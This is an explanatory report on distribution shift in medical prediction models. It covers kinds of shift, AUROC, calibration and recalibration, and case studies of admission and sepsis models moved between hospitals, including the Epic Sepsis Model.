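# Distribution shift across hospitals and after major events

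## What distribution shift is and how a prediction model is judged

A prediction model estimates the chance of an outcome from known facts about a case. It learns how such facts relate to the outcome from past records. Distribution shift is a difference between those records and the data the model is later used on. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues call it a major cause of failure in medical AI systems in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

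A triage model, which uses what staff know at or soon after a patient's arrival in an emergency department, shows how the problem arises. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, built one at Southampton General Hospital in England. It uses the patient's age, how they arrived, their main complaint, the vital signs nurses record at triage and the conditions listed at earlier visits. From these it estimates the chance, as a number between 0 and 1, that the hospital will admit the patient rather than send them home. Staff could use the estimate to prepare beds or to check their own sorting of patients.

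A hospital might train such a model on its own visits, find that it works well and pass it to a hospital in another city, much as researchers have done with an admission model in Boston and Los Angeles. The first hospital is the source site and the second is the target site. The model is the same after the move, but the patients are different, and the second hospital has its own forms, testing habits and standards for admitting patients.

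### Which part of the data changes

Write x for everything the model takes in about a patient, and y for the outcome, with y = 1 for an admission and y = 0 for a discharge. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the frequency of every combination of inputs and outcome. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, wanted to tidy a field in which researchers used several names for one thing and one name for several things. They define dataset shift, their term for distribution shift, as any case in which P(x, y) differs between training and use. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

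P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

Here P(x) is the mix of patients, and P(y | x) is the chance of admission for a patient with given inputs. P(y) is the overall admission rate, and P(x | y) is the distribution of inputs among admitted patients or among discharged patients. The main kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. For example, a target site in a retirement town may see far more people over 80 than the source site, yet admit an 80-year-old with a given complaint and vital signs just as often. The same shift occurs when a catalogue shop expands into a city with more young families, provided that each type of household buys as often as it did in the shop's original market. If a model had captured P(y | x) perfectly, its predicted risks would still be correct. Real models only approximate it, and the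 approximation tends to be worst for patients who were rare in the training data. Differences in the inputs are common. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, a March 2026 study, compared three intensive-care datasets in pairs and found that, in each pair, between 18 and 29 of the 48 measurements differed significantly in all four of mean, variance, minimum and maximum.

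In prevalence shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) stays the same. For a model that predicts influenza, this happens during a winter wave, when a larger share of coughing patients has the disease but symptoms have not changed among patients with influenza or among those without it. An online shop sees a similar change in the weeks before Christmas, when a larger share of visitors come to buy but buyers and browsers each click as they did before. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this prior probability shift, and other researchers call it label shift. It also changes P(y | x), since a patient with the same cough is now more likely to have influenza, but this change is regular enough that a short formula can undo it.

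Concept shift is a change in P(y | x) that a new prevalence cannot explain. For example, the target site may have an observation unit and send home patients with chest pain whom the source site would have admitted. At the shop, visitors who looked at a coat three times used to buy it, but after a rival cut its price, they began to buy it there instead. *A unifying view* uses a stricter definition that also requires the other factor to stay the same, which will seldom happen in hospitals. In a real case, the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a sepsis alert in April 2020. Finlayson and colleagues explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis that the model had learned.

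Moreno-Torres and colleagues also limit covariate shift to problems in which the inputs cause the outcome, and prevalence shift to problems in which the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes its symptoms. Hospital admission fits neither category well. Illness causes the symptoms, but a doctor then uses the symptoms to decide whether to admit the patient, so either kind of shift can affect a triage model.

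### When the record changes and the patient does not

The inputs to a model are entries in a record, and two hospitals can record the same patient differently. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) give this as one reason for the claim in their title, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, along with differences between patient populations and changes over time. In one of their examples, 40 clinicians in 19 hospitals examined 2,407 patients with an ovarian tumour. The share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% across clinicians, partly because some asked more thoroughly and because they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. More precise measurements can also make a model perform worse if it learned from rough ones.

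A test result reflects both the patient's condition and the doctor's decision to order the test. If doctors at the source site order a D-dimer test, a blood test for clots, only when they suspect a clot, the presence of a result is itself a warning sign. It means very little at a site that runs the test on everyone with chest pain. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a June 2025 study of several hospitals, found shifts at one hospital when the number of D-dimer tests changed, and again when there was a change in the number of BNP tests, which doctors use for heart failure. At two other hospitals, the researchers detected no shift after the switch to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage. Finlayson and colleagues had listed this switch among the common causes of shift, so even a plausible cause needs to be checked against the data.

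The same thing happens with blank fields. Suppose nurses at the source site don't measure blood pressure in patients who look well, so the model learns to associate a blank with low risk. If nurses at the target site measure everyone except the patients they rush straight to resuscitation, the sickest patients in the department will have blank fields, and the model will give them low scores.

Codes can change too. When hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, some of the definitions behind their diagnoses changed, and a model that relies on the old codes may make errors with the new ones. Sometimes the outcome being predicted is itself a code. Finlayson and colleagues note that documented sepsis rose measurably when hospitals could claim different payments for sepsis than for other causes of death. For a model that predicts recorded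 sepsis, the prevalence of the outcome would then be higher even if no more patients fell ill.

A single event can cause several of these changes at once. When COVID-19 reached Southampton, fewer people walked into the emergency department and fewer came with wounds. Those who came were older on average, a change in P(x), and the hospital admitted a larger share of them, a change in P(y). Staff also recorded vital signs for a larger fraction of visits. Duckworth and colleagues could not tell how much of the model's loss of accuracy came from patients of a kind it had always predicted poorly and how much from a changed link between inputs and outcome. Moreno-Torres and colleagues had set such mixed cases aside in 2012 because they considered them rarer than the pure kinds and too hard to solve. The second reason has held up better, since no test of inputs alone can show whether P(y | x) has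 changed, although such tests can compare old and new inputs before anyone knows the outcomes.

### Ranking, calibration and alerts

Researchers check whether a model still works through external validation, which tests the finished model on data from a site or period not used in its training. Such a test can produce a confusing number of scores. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) review 32 measures and warn against 15. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, appeared in December 2025. A few measures are enough to understand most of what goes wrong under distribution shift.

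The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the chance that the model gives a random case (a patient with the outcome) a higher score than a random non-case. Suppose the outcome is hospital admission, and two admitted patients have scores of 0.8 and 0.4, while three discharged patients have scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The admitted patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of an admitted and a discharged patient, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a programming error that divided every predicted risk by 100 would not change it, even though every patient would then have a predicted risk of 1% or less.

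Calibration, which the AUROC does not measure, is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. A model can lose calibration and still rank patients as well as before. Van Calster and colleagues recount the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, using records of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 the model predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, while actual deaths had fallen to 2.8%. Over the decade the AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. Predictions rose because patients were older and more of them had had a recent heart attack. Deaths probably fell because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved. If so, covariate shift and concept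 shift had opposite effects on the death rate, and a hospital that followed only the AUROC would have noticed neither.

How much calibration worsens at a new site depends on how different that site is. In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained models on data from patients who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver, then tested each model at other hospitals. Predictions from the Johns Hopkins Hospital models in Baltimore differed from the observed risk of recurrence by an average of less than 10 percentage points in Rotterdam and Yokohama, but by nearly 35 in Graz. After five years, 62% of patients in Graz were alive and free of recurrence, compared with about a quarter or fewer at the other three hospitals. Testing the models only in Rotterdam would have made them seem fit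 for use at other hospitals, including Graz.

Many hospital models also raise an alert when a patient's score exceeds a set value, called the alert threshold. Setting it requires weighing the harm of false alarms against the harm of missed cases. A threshold of 10% means that doctors will accept up to nine false alarms for each true one. Three further measures depend on the threshold. Sensitivity is the share of cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and it matters most to a doctor who has just received an alert.

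Van Calster and colleagues calculate these measures for ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Their data cover 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. At a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 414 of the 434 women with cancer, a sensitivity of 95%. It did not flag 296 of the 460 women with benign tumours, a specificity of 64%. Of the 578 women it flagged, 414 had cancer, so the positive predictive value was 72%. The AUROC was 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted.

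Nearly half of those women had cancer, and the positive predictive value depends heavily on that share. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, and both stay the same at two hospitals with 1,000 patients each.

| | 20% have the outcome | 2% have the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome | 200 | 20 |
| Of these, flagged | 120 | 12 |
| Patients without the outcome | 800 | 980 |
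| Of these, flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 120 of 200 = 60% | 12 of 110 = 11% |

Most alerts are right at the first hospital, but about eight in nine are wrong at the second because cases make up a much smaller share of its patients. The model tells cases from non-cases equally well at both hospitals, with the same AUROC. Staff at the second hospital would still have good reason to start ignoring the alerts.

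The same arithmetic can make a model look better than it is. In Southampton, the average precision, which summarizes the positive predictive value across all thresholds, rose during the first wave of COVID-19 while the AUROC fell. Duckworth and colleagues attribute the rise to the higher admission rate. When the hospital admits a larger share of the people who come in, a larger share of the predicted admissions are correct.

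A weakness of the AUROC is that it depends on how varied the patients are. Ranking patients by risk is easier in a group that mixes healthy 20-year-olds with frail 90-year-olds than in a group of similar patients. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* cites a test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, whose median AUROC was 0.76 in the data used to develop them and 0.64 in outside data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the outside figure to 0.68. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that about a third of the drop came from more uniform groups of patients, which would have lowered even a perfect model's AUROC.

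### Recalibration, retraining and the odds correction

When only the prevalence has changed, a hospital can repair the predictions without touching the inside of the model. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, address this situation, which arises for example when researchers train a model on a sample in which they have deliberately over-represented the sick. The correction is easiest to follow in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A risk of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Bayes' rule gives the odds of the outcome for a patient with inputs x:

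odds(y = 1 | x) = [P(x | y = 1) / P(x | y = 0)] × [P(y = 1) / P(y = 0)]

The first bracket compares how common these inputs are among cases and among non-cases. In a pure prevalence shift it does not change. The second bracket is the overall odds of the outcome, and it is the only part that needs replacing:

new predicted odds = old predicted odds × (new outcome odds / old outcome odds)

Suppose the outcome rate falls from 20% to 2%, as in the table. The outcome odds fall from 0.25 to about 0.0204, a ratio of about 0.082, and the correction multiplies each patient's odds by that ratio. For a patient the model put at 50%, the odds go from 1 to 0.082 and the corrected risk is 7.5%. For a patient at 80%, the odds go from 4 to 0.33 and the corrected risk is about 25%. A logistic regression adds up weighted inputs to get the logarithm of the odds, so the correction only adds one constant, as Count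 Bayesie's *Prior Probability in Logistic Regression* shows.

The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same positive constant, so it doesn't change how patients rank by risk. The AUROC depends only on that ranking, so it stays the same. If the hospital keeps its alert threshold at 50%, the patient whose predicted risk fell from 50% to 7.5% no longer triggers an alert, and the model raises fewer false alarms but misses more cases. If the hospital lowers the threshold to 7.5%, the model flags the same patients as before. The correction makes the predicted risks accurate, which helps in choosing a threshold, but no threshold will give a better trade-off between sensitivity and specificity than was already available.

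The odds correction is the simplest form of recalibration, which means adjusting a model's output to local risk without changing how it weighs the inputs. A common fuller version, logistic recalibration, also adjusts the spread of the predictions, for example by narrowing it when high predictions are too high and low ones are too low. Like the odds correction, it keeps patients in the same order of risk, so, as Van Calster and colleagues note, it cannot improve discrimination, which is how well the model ranks patients.

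Retraining means fitting the model again on newer or local data, which can change its weights to reflect what a blank field or a fever now means. It requires data on local patients whose outcomes the hospital already knows. Finlayson and colleagues advise recalibrating the model when the incidence of a disease has shifted, and retraining it if that isn't enough. They advise retraining without trying recalibration first when a new treatment has arrived or when the old data format has no direct counterpart in the new one.

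A fall in the AUROC is therefore a useful clue that something besides prevalence has changed, because prevalence shift alone does not lower it, apart from chance variation in the sample. If the new patients are merely more alike, retraining can recover little of the loss. If the inputs have changed their meaning, retraining may recover a good deal, but it needs data in which the new meaning appears. In the liver-surgery study, Bertsimas and colleagues refitted their models without such data, using the same patients as before but giving more weight to those who were under-represented compared with a broader population. Calibration at other hospitals improved for most of the training groups, but the ranking of patients hardly changed.

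## An admission model moved between three emergency departments

Emergency department staff usually decide whether to admit a patient near the end of the visit, and only then start looking for a bed. A model that predicts the decision within the first hour would let them request the bed earlier. In *Prediction across healthcare settings*, Barak-Corren, Chaudhari and colleagues (2021) tested how well such a model works outside the hospital where it was trained. They used a year of visits from each of three American emergency departments, 288,962 in all.

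Two of the departments belong to children's hospitals, one in Boston and one in Los Angeles, where the median patient was 6 and 4 years old. South Shore Hospital in Weymouth, Massachusetts, is a general hospital, and its median patient was 46. Boston admitted 19.1% of patients, Los Angeles 7.9% and South Shore 26.9%. (The paper's own counts put Boston at 19.7%, but its other results fit the printed figure.)

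The models could use anything the hospitals routinely recorded in the first 60 minutes, including age, vital signs, the triage score, earlier admissions, the distance from the patient's home, and the tests and drugs staff had ordered. Missing entries also counted as inputs, so a model could learn from the absence of a blood test order. The researchers picked the 20 most useful inputs from thousands of candidates and gave them to XGBoost, a program that builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it.

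### Four ways to give a hospital a model

In the simplest approach, which the paper calls ready-made, the researchers trained a model at each hospital and applied it unchanged at the other two. They compared this with three approaches that use local data. They trained each site-specific model on a random 70% of a hospital's own visits and tested it on the other 30%. They trained the uniform model on 70% of the visits to all three hospitals combined. For a calibrated model, they selected the 20 inputs using one hospital's data, then fitted a model with those inputs to another hospital's visits.

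The AUROC for every combination was as follows:

| Model | Tested in Boston | Tested in Los Angeles | Tested at South Shore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site-specific | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Uniform | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Ready-made, from Boston | – | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Ready-made, from Los Angeles | 0.62 | – | 0.65 |
| Ready-made, from South Shore | 0.64 | 0.62 | – |
| Calibrated, inputs chosen in Boston | – | 0.92 | 0.91 |
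| Calibrated, inputs chosen in Los Angeles | 0.87 | – | 0.91 |
| Calibrated, inputs chosen at South Shore | 0.88 | 0.92 | – |

Only the ready-made models were tested at a hospital that contributed no training data, and they did much worse than the others. Many patients came more than once, and the researchers split the data by visit, so some patients probably appear in both the training and test data. This overlap may slightly inflate the local models' scores, but it could hardly explain gaps of 0.2 or 0.3.

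The worst result came from using the Los Angeles model in Boston, where its sensitivity was 10% at a threshold that gave 90% specificity. Of every 1,000 visits to the Boston department, 191 end in admission and 809 in discharge. The model flags 19 of the 191 and 81 of the 809, so 19 of its 100 alerts are right. Boston admits 19% of all patients, so reserving beds for 100 patients picked at random would work just as well. With the same 81 false alarms, Boston's own model flags 130 of the 191 admissions. The Los Angeles model's AUROC is still above 0.5 because it ranks patients somewhat better than chance below the alert threshold.

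The positive predictive value would have been a poor guide to which model had transferred well. The Boston model ranked patients far better in Los Angeles (AUROC 0.85) than the Los Angeles model did at South Shore (0.65). But 53% of the Los Angeles model's flags were correct, compared with 31% of the Boston model's, because South Shore admits more than three times as large a share of its patients as the Los Angeles department does.

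Even these figures depend on some local data. Specificity is 90% for every model at every hospital, which implies that the researchers set each threshold using outcomes from the target site. A hospital that kept the imported model's original threshold could have had far more alerts or almost none.

### Boston to Los Angeles and back

The Boston model lost 0.08 in Los Angeles against the local model, while the Los Angeles model lost 0.28 in Boston. Barak-Corren and colleagues note that the Boston model had moved from one children's hospital to another, which may be why it did better in Los Angeles than at a general hospital in its own state. That can't explain why the two losses differed, because the Los Angeles model also moved between children's hospitals. The record software can't explain the difference either, since both hospitals used the same vendor's system.

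The difference in admission rates doesn't explain the loss on its own either, because a pure prevalence shift doesn't change the AUROC. A calibrated model, fitted in Boston to the 20 inputs chosen in Los Angeles, reached 0.87, only 0.03 below the model that used Boston's own choice of inputs. So the inputs chosen in Los Angeles were also useful in Boston, and most of the loss came from the relationship the Los Angeles model had learned between those inputs and admission.

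Some differences between the hospitals suggest what that might have been. Boston, a national referral centre, admitted 11% of patients who lived within 10 miles and about half of those who travelled 100 miles. In Los Angeles the rate rose from 6% to about 30% with distance. A history of admissions was also highly predictive in Boston and at South Shore, where patients admitted on more than half of their earlier visits had a 90% chance of admission. The paper does not report the same for Los Angeles. A model trained there might therefore give too little weight to facts that strongly predict admission in Boston.

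The Boston model was also the best of the imported models at South Shore. Perhaps Boston's mixture of local children and seriously ill referrals made its data better for training. Los Angeles had more visits but fewer admissions to learn from, 9,843 compared with Boston's 14,979. The study did not test these explanations, which would be hard to separate with only three hospitals.

### What the calibrated and uniform models really are

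The paper's abstract describes the calibrated approach as a ready-made model "re-calibrated using site-specific data". But according to the methods section, the second hospital received only a list of 20 inputs and calculated new weights from its own training data. In this report's terms, this is retraining with a fixed list of inputs, which is more thorough than recalibration.

Ordinary recalibration could not have raised the AUROC in Boston from 0.62 to 0.87, because it keeps patients in the same order. A hospital that buys an imported model would therefore need thousands of its own visits with known outcomes, and staff who can fit a model to them, rather than only the light local adjustment that a buyer might infer from the calibrated results. The hospital would still avoid having to sort through thousands of possible inputs.

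The uniform model has a similar problem. A note under the results table describes it as trained on Boston data and applied elsewhere without adjustment, which is the definition of a ready-made model. According to the methods section, it was trained on data from all three hospitals. The methods section must be right, because in Los Angeles the uniform model scored 0.93 and the ready-made Boston model scored 0.85. The high score therefore shows that one model can serve three hospitals that all contributed training data, but not how well it would do at a fourth.

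A hospital can adapt an existing model instead of using it unchanged or fitting a new one. Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, tested a COVID-19 screening model across four hospital trusts in the English health service. They compared using it unchanged, choosing a threshold locally, and fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on local data. They judged all three approaches clinically effective, so a ready-made model does not always fail as badly as the Los Angeles model did in Boston.

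### Inputs that record what clinicians do

Barak-Corren and colleagues had noticed some odd predictors in earlier versions of their admission model. At one hospital, an order for a blood calcium test strongly predicted admission, whatever the result, because staff ordered calcium as part of a routine set of tests for the more critically ill. At another, patients with a recorded height were more likely to be admitted, because staff measured height almost exclusively in patients who needed chemotherapy or had a severe eating disorder.

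Both inputs record a clinician's judgement, as an order for a D-dimer test does, and a model can use that judgement only where clinicians express it in the same way. Suppose one hospital orders calcium for 60% of the patients it admits and 5% of those it sends home. A calcium order then multiplies the odds of admission by 12. If the hospital admits 20% of its patients (odds of 0.25), a patient with a calcium order has odds of 3, or a 75% chance of admission. Now suppose a second hospital has the same admission rate but includes calcium in its standard blood panel, and orders it for 50% of admitted patients and 40% of the others. There, a calcium order multiplies the odds by only 1.25, and the chance of admission is 24%. A model from the first hospital that used only the calcium order would still give these patients a 75% chance, and they would make up 42% of all patients at the second hospital.

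This is concept shift, and the odds correction would not fix it, because a mildly ill patient with a routine calcium test would still rank above a sicker patient without one.

The models in the three-hospital study used many inputs of this type. At the two children's hospitals, the number of laboratory tests ordered in the first hour predicted admission. At South Shore, having an electrocardiogram in the first hour predicted it. Half of the patients who had one were admitted, compared with 19% of the rest. Some models also used particular staff members or ZIP codes, which may have no predictive value at another hospital. The researchers did not remove these inputs and repeat the transfer, so the study can't show how much of the loss the inputs caused.

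Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, made this kind of comparison in intensive care, using models that predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of a patient's stay. The basic model used mainly the latest values, such as the most recent heart rate. A second model added trends and variability over the 48 hours. A third also included when and how often staff had taken each measurement, which depends partly on how worried they were and partly on the unit's routines.

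Pike trained all the versions on 7,762 patients from one institution. On later patients from the same institution, adding trends raised the AUROC from 0.849 to 0.870, and adding the timing and frequency of measurements raised it to 0.876. At 204 other American hospitals, adding trends raised the AUROC from 0.790 to 0.819, but adding timing and frequency brought no further improvement (0.818). On log loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions most heavily, the version with timing and frequency was slightly worse, though the difference was within the range of chance. It was clearly worse when Pike weighted every hospital equally so that the largest ones did not dominate.

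By contrast, models trained on the many hospitals kept the benefit of timing and frequency when moved to the single institution. This held even when Pike cut the training data to 7,762 patients to match the original model. Adding more patients from the single institution brought no clear improvement elsewhere. Models trained on data from many different routines may learn which aspects of measurement reflect illness everywhere, although Pike cautions that the two groups of patients also differed in other ways.

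Pike also deleted measurements at random to simulate a hospital monitoring patients less closely. With a quarter of the measurements left, the version that used timing and frequency did worse than the one that didn't. Retraining on similarly thin records restored its advantage, but the retrained model did worse on complete records. Recalibration restored the advantage with half the measurements left, but did not clearly restore it with a quarter. Clinicians do not skip measurements at random, so a real change of routine could be easier or harder to correct.

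Pike cites two other studies from 2026 with similar findings. Yamamoto and colleagues found that such features made models predicting death from sepsis transfer less well, and Zou and colleagues found that they added little to predictions of kidney injury. Measurement habits can make a model less portable, but the harm that Pike measured is tiny compared with the losses between Boston, Los Angeles and South Shore. Part of the reason may be that death depends less on local policy than admission does.

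### Hospitals where the losses were smaller

The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, provides the closest comparison because its models also predicted admission. In *Assessing the Generalizability of a Clinical Machine Learning Model*, Ryu, Romero-Brufau and colleagues (2022) trained a separate model at each of five Mayo emergency departments and tested every model at every site. The departments ranged from Rochester, Minnesota, a referral centre with 78,000 visits a year, to New Prague, also in Minnesota, which has four beds. To make the comparison fair, the researchers reduced each site's data to the size of the smallest site's dataset. The table gives the AUROC for each pair of training and test sites.

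| Trained at | Rochester | Phoenix | Eau Claire | Austin | New Prague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rochester | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Phoenix | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Eau Claire | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Austin | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| New Prague | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

Much of the variation in transfer performance, from 0.71 to 0.93, comes from the sites themselves. Every model did well in Eau Claire, Wisconsin, and most did better there than at the site where they were trained. Admission decisions in Eau Claire seem easier to predict, for reasons the study did not establish. A fairer measure of transfer is how far an imported model falls short of the local one. Across the 20 moves, the median shortfall is 0.03 and the largest is 0.11, which occurred in both directions between Rochester and New Prague. For the six ready-made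 models in the three-hospital study, the shortfall ranged from 0.08 to 0.31.

The smaller differences in the Mayo table deserve little trust because each test set held only about 400 visits. The paper reports standard deviations of about 0.001, but these measure how much the AUROC changes when one visit is left out. The uncertainty between different samples of patients is about twenty times larger. The poor match between Rochester and New Prague is more believable because it appears in both directions and involves the two most dissimilar departments.

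Differences in admission rates can't explain why the Mayo models transferred better, since Mayo's rates ranged from 18% to 49%. The Mayo departments shared a health system that had already standardized its data, and the average patient age at each was in the fifties. The inputs were also ones that staff would probably have within 15 minutes of arrival, which leaves less time for local habits to affect the record but does not exclude them. Whether the patient had had an electrocardiogram was among the ten most important inputs at all five sites. An order can evidently remain informative when a model moves between hospitals if staff at both place it for similar reasons.

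A model trained on pooled data from all five departments, with the same reduced amount from each, did better than the local model in Rochester, Phoenix and New Prague, and slightly worse in Eau Claire and Austin. The largest gain was in New Prague, where the pooled model scored 0.86 and the local model 0.82. The hospitals in Boston, Los Angeles and South Shore had gained nothing from pooling, but each had tens of thousands of visits of its own. Mayo later began using an admission model at six emergency departments. Ryu, Hinton and colleagues, in *Real-World Performance of Emergency Department Admission Prediction Ai Model*, report AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.86 across those sites over six months.

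Models that predict death have often lost less accuracy when moved to new hospitals. Researchers in Singapore built one such model, a points system called the Score for Emergency Risk Prediction (SERP), from facts available at triage. When a large hospital in Seoul applied SERP to 285,523 of its visits, the AUROC was 0.81 for death in hospital and 0.80 for death within 30 days, compared with 0.72 and 0.74 for the triage scale that Korean nurses used. For deaths soon after the visit, however, SERP had no advantage over older scores.

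Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Inter hospital external validation of interpretable machine learning based triage score*, then built a separate version at each of three Korean hospitals, this time to predict death within two days. They first converted all the records to a common format with shared codes. Tested at each other's hospitals, the scores had AUROCs between 0.885 and 0.930, and none was more than 0.03 below the local version. The patients differed widely, though. At one hospital 74% of those who died had cancer, compared with 10% or less at the other two. The scores relied on age, consciousness and vital signs, and a very low blood pressure is dangerous in any hospital. Only about 6 in 1,000 visits ended in death within two days, so these estimates are less certain than the large number of visits suggests.

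A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still predict risks that are too inaccurate to use. In *External validation of a paediatric SMART triage model*, Kigo, Kamau and colleagues (2023) tested a model for sick children, developed in Jinja, Uganda, at two hospitals in Kenya. The model uses nine inputs, including temperature, pallor and the parent's level of concern. Its AUROC was 0.83 at one Kenyan hospital and 0.78 at the other, but its predictions did not match the observed risks. At the first hospital, where 8.9% of the children had the outcome (in most cases admission), the researchers recalibrated the model by lowering the constant in its equation from −32.888 to −34.393.

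That change multiplies every child's odds by about 0.22 without changing their ranking. A child at 40%, the model's threshold for an emergency, drops to about 13%, and a child at 8%, the border between non-urgent and priority cases, drops to about 2%. The old thresholds would therefore have missed many sick children after recalibration, and Kigo and colleagues concluded that each hospital needed new ones. A clinic that only wanted to see the sickest children first could use the ranking and ignore the thresholds.

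More recent validations report very high AUROCs, which can hide a loss of precision. *Development and External Validation of a High-Precision Model for Predicting ICU Admission*, a 2025 preprint, tested a triage model that predicts intensive care or death within six hours. The AUROC fell only from 0.966 on the training data to 0.949 on data from another institution, but the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure closely related to the average precision reported in Southampton, fell from 0.736 to 0.602. The outcome was about equally common in both datasets, at 3.4% and 3.5% of visits, so the drop means that more of the highest-scoring patients were false alarms. When an outcome is this rare, the AUROC mostly reflects how well the model ranks the many patients who were never in danger. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash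 and colleagues, 2025) found the same contrast for sepsis, with AUROCs of 0.906 to 0.960 at four new sites but areas under the precision-recall curve of only 0.177 to 0.252.

### Foundation models and language models

Most of these models learned a single task from at most a few hospitals. A foundation model for health records first learns general patterns from many records, often by predicting what comes next in them, and then adapts to a particular task. In principle, it could learn what a calcium order means in many settings before it is used at a new hospital. It is not yet clear whether the performance of foundation models drops less when they move between hospitals.

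*Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) describes a model that is trained to forecast patients' measurements in several intensive-care datasets, then fine-tuned on the dataset where predictions are needed. The researchers expect this to give the model a more general understanding of each measurement and its usual range. But fine-tuning requires data from local patients with known outcomes, so even if the method works well, it improves on site-specific training without giving a hospital a model it can use unchanged.

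Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, is more doubtful and calls current models brittle under distribution shift. Zheng argues that researchers know little about how models trained on coded health records behave with unfamiliar groups of patients. The advantage of pretraining also shrinks where known outcomes are scarce or where groups of patients behave differently, and a new hospital may well have both problems. Zheng is arguing for a different design, so this account is partly advocacy.

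One of Zheng's reasons relates to the earlier example of the calcium test. A laboratory result is often missing because a clinician thought the test unnecessary, and a model trained on raw records can learn clinicians' testing habits along with the medicine. A larger dataset will not necessarily help, because it may still come from one place. GatorTron, a clinical language model, was trained on tens of billions of words, all from a single health system. If Pike's result from intensive care also applies here, data from many hospitals would improve transfer more than a larger amount from one.

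Language models allow prediction models to use the text of clinical notes. In *Validation of a machine learning model for predicting early deterioration*, Lee, Ruffolo and colleagues (2026) used one to turn the free-text notes of triage nurses in Toronto into numbers, which they combined with age, vital signs and triage scores to predict intensive care or death within seven days. Their data covered 17,481 adult visits over six months. One version of the model had an AUROC of 0.75 and another had 0.90, though the two differed only in how heavily the training weighted the rare outcome. The effect is surprisingly large for such a change, which is a reason to repeat the study.

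The nurses' notes improved the predictions, but they also contain local abbreviations and phrasing that could make a model as dependent on its hospital as a testing routine does. The Toronto results alone can't show whether this happens, and finding out would require notes from elsewhere. Lee and colleagues want a shadow test first, in which the model scores patients as they arrive but clinicians do not act on its output.

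## A sepsis alert used in hundreds of hospitals

Hospitals often skip a shadow test when they buy a finished model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that American health systems commonly switch on sepsis alerts without checking them on their own patients.

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, also occur in many patients who don't have it. Epic Systems sells the record software that more than half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model to help staff spot sepsis sooner, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model is a logistic regression that Epic built from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015,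 according to the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation. Every 15 minutes it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

### The first version outside Epic's own tests

Epic's documentation reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63.

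Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays (7%). At an alert threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic suggested, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 sepsis cases (33%) and missed 1,709 (67%). The other 6,128 flagged stays were false alarms, giving a positive predictive value of 12%. Flagging 18% of stays at random would have caught 18% of the cases, so the model did slightly less than twice as well as chance. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis it caught had not received timely antibiotics.

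Michigan might have been an unusual hospital. In 2023 Lyons and colleagues compared the model's performance at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's summary, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The study period includes the pandemic, and *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) separately counts sepsis alerts from that time.

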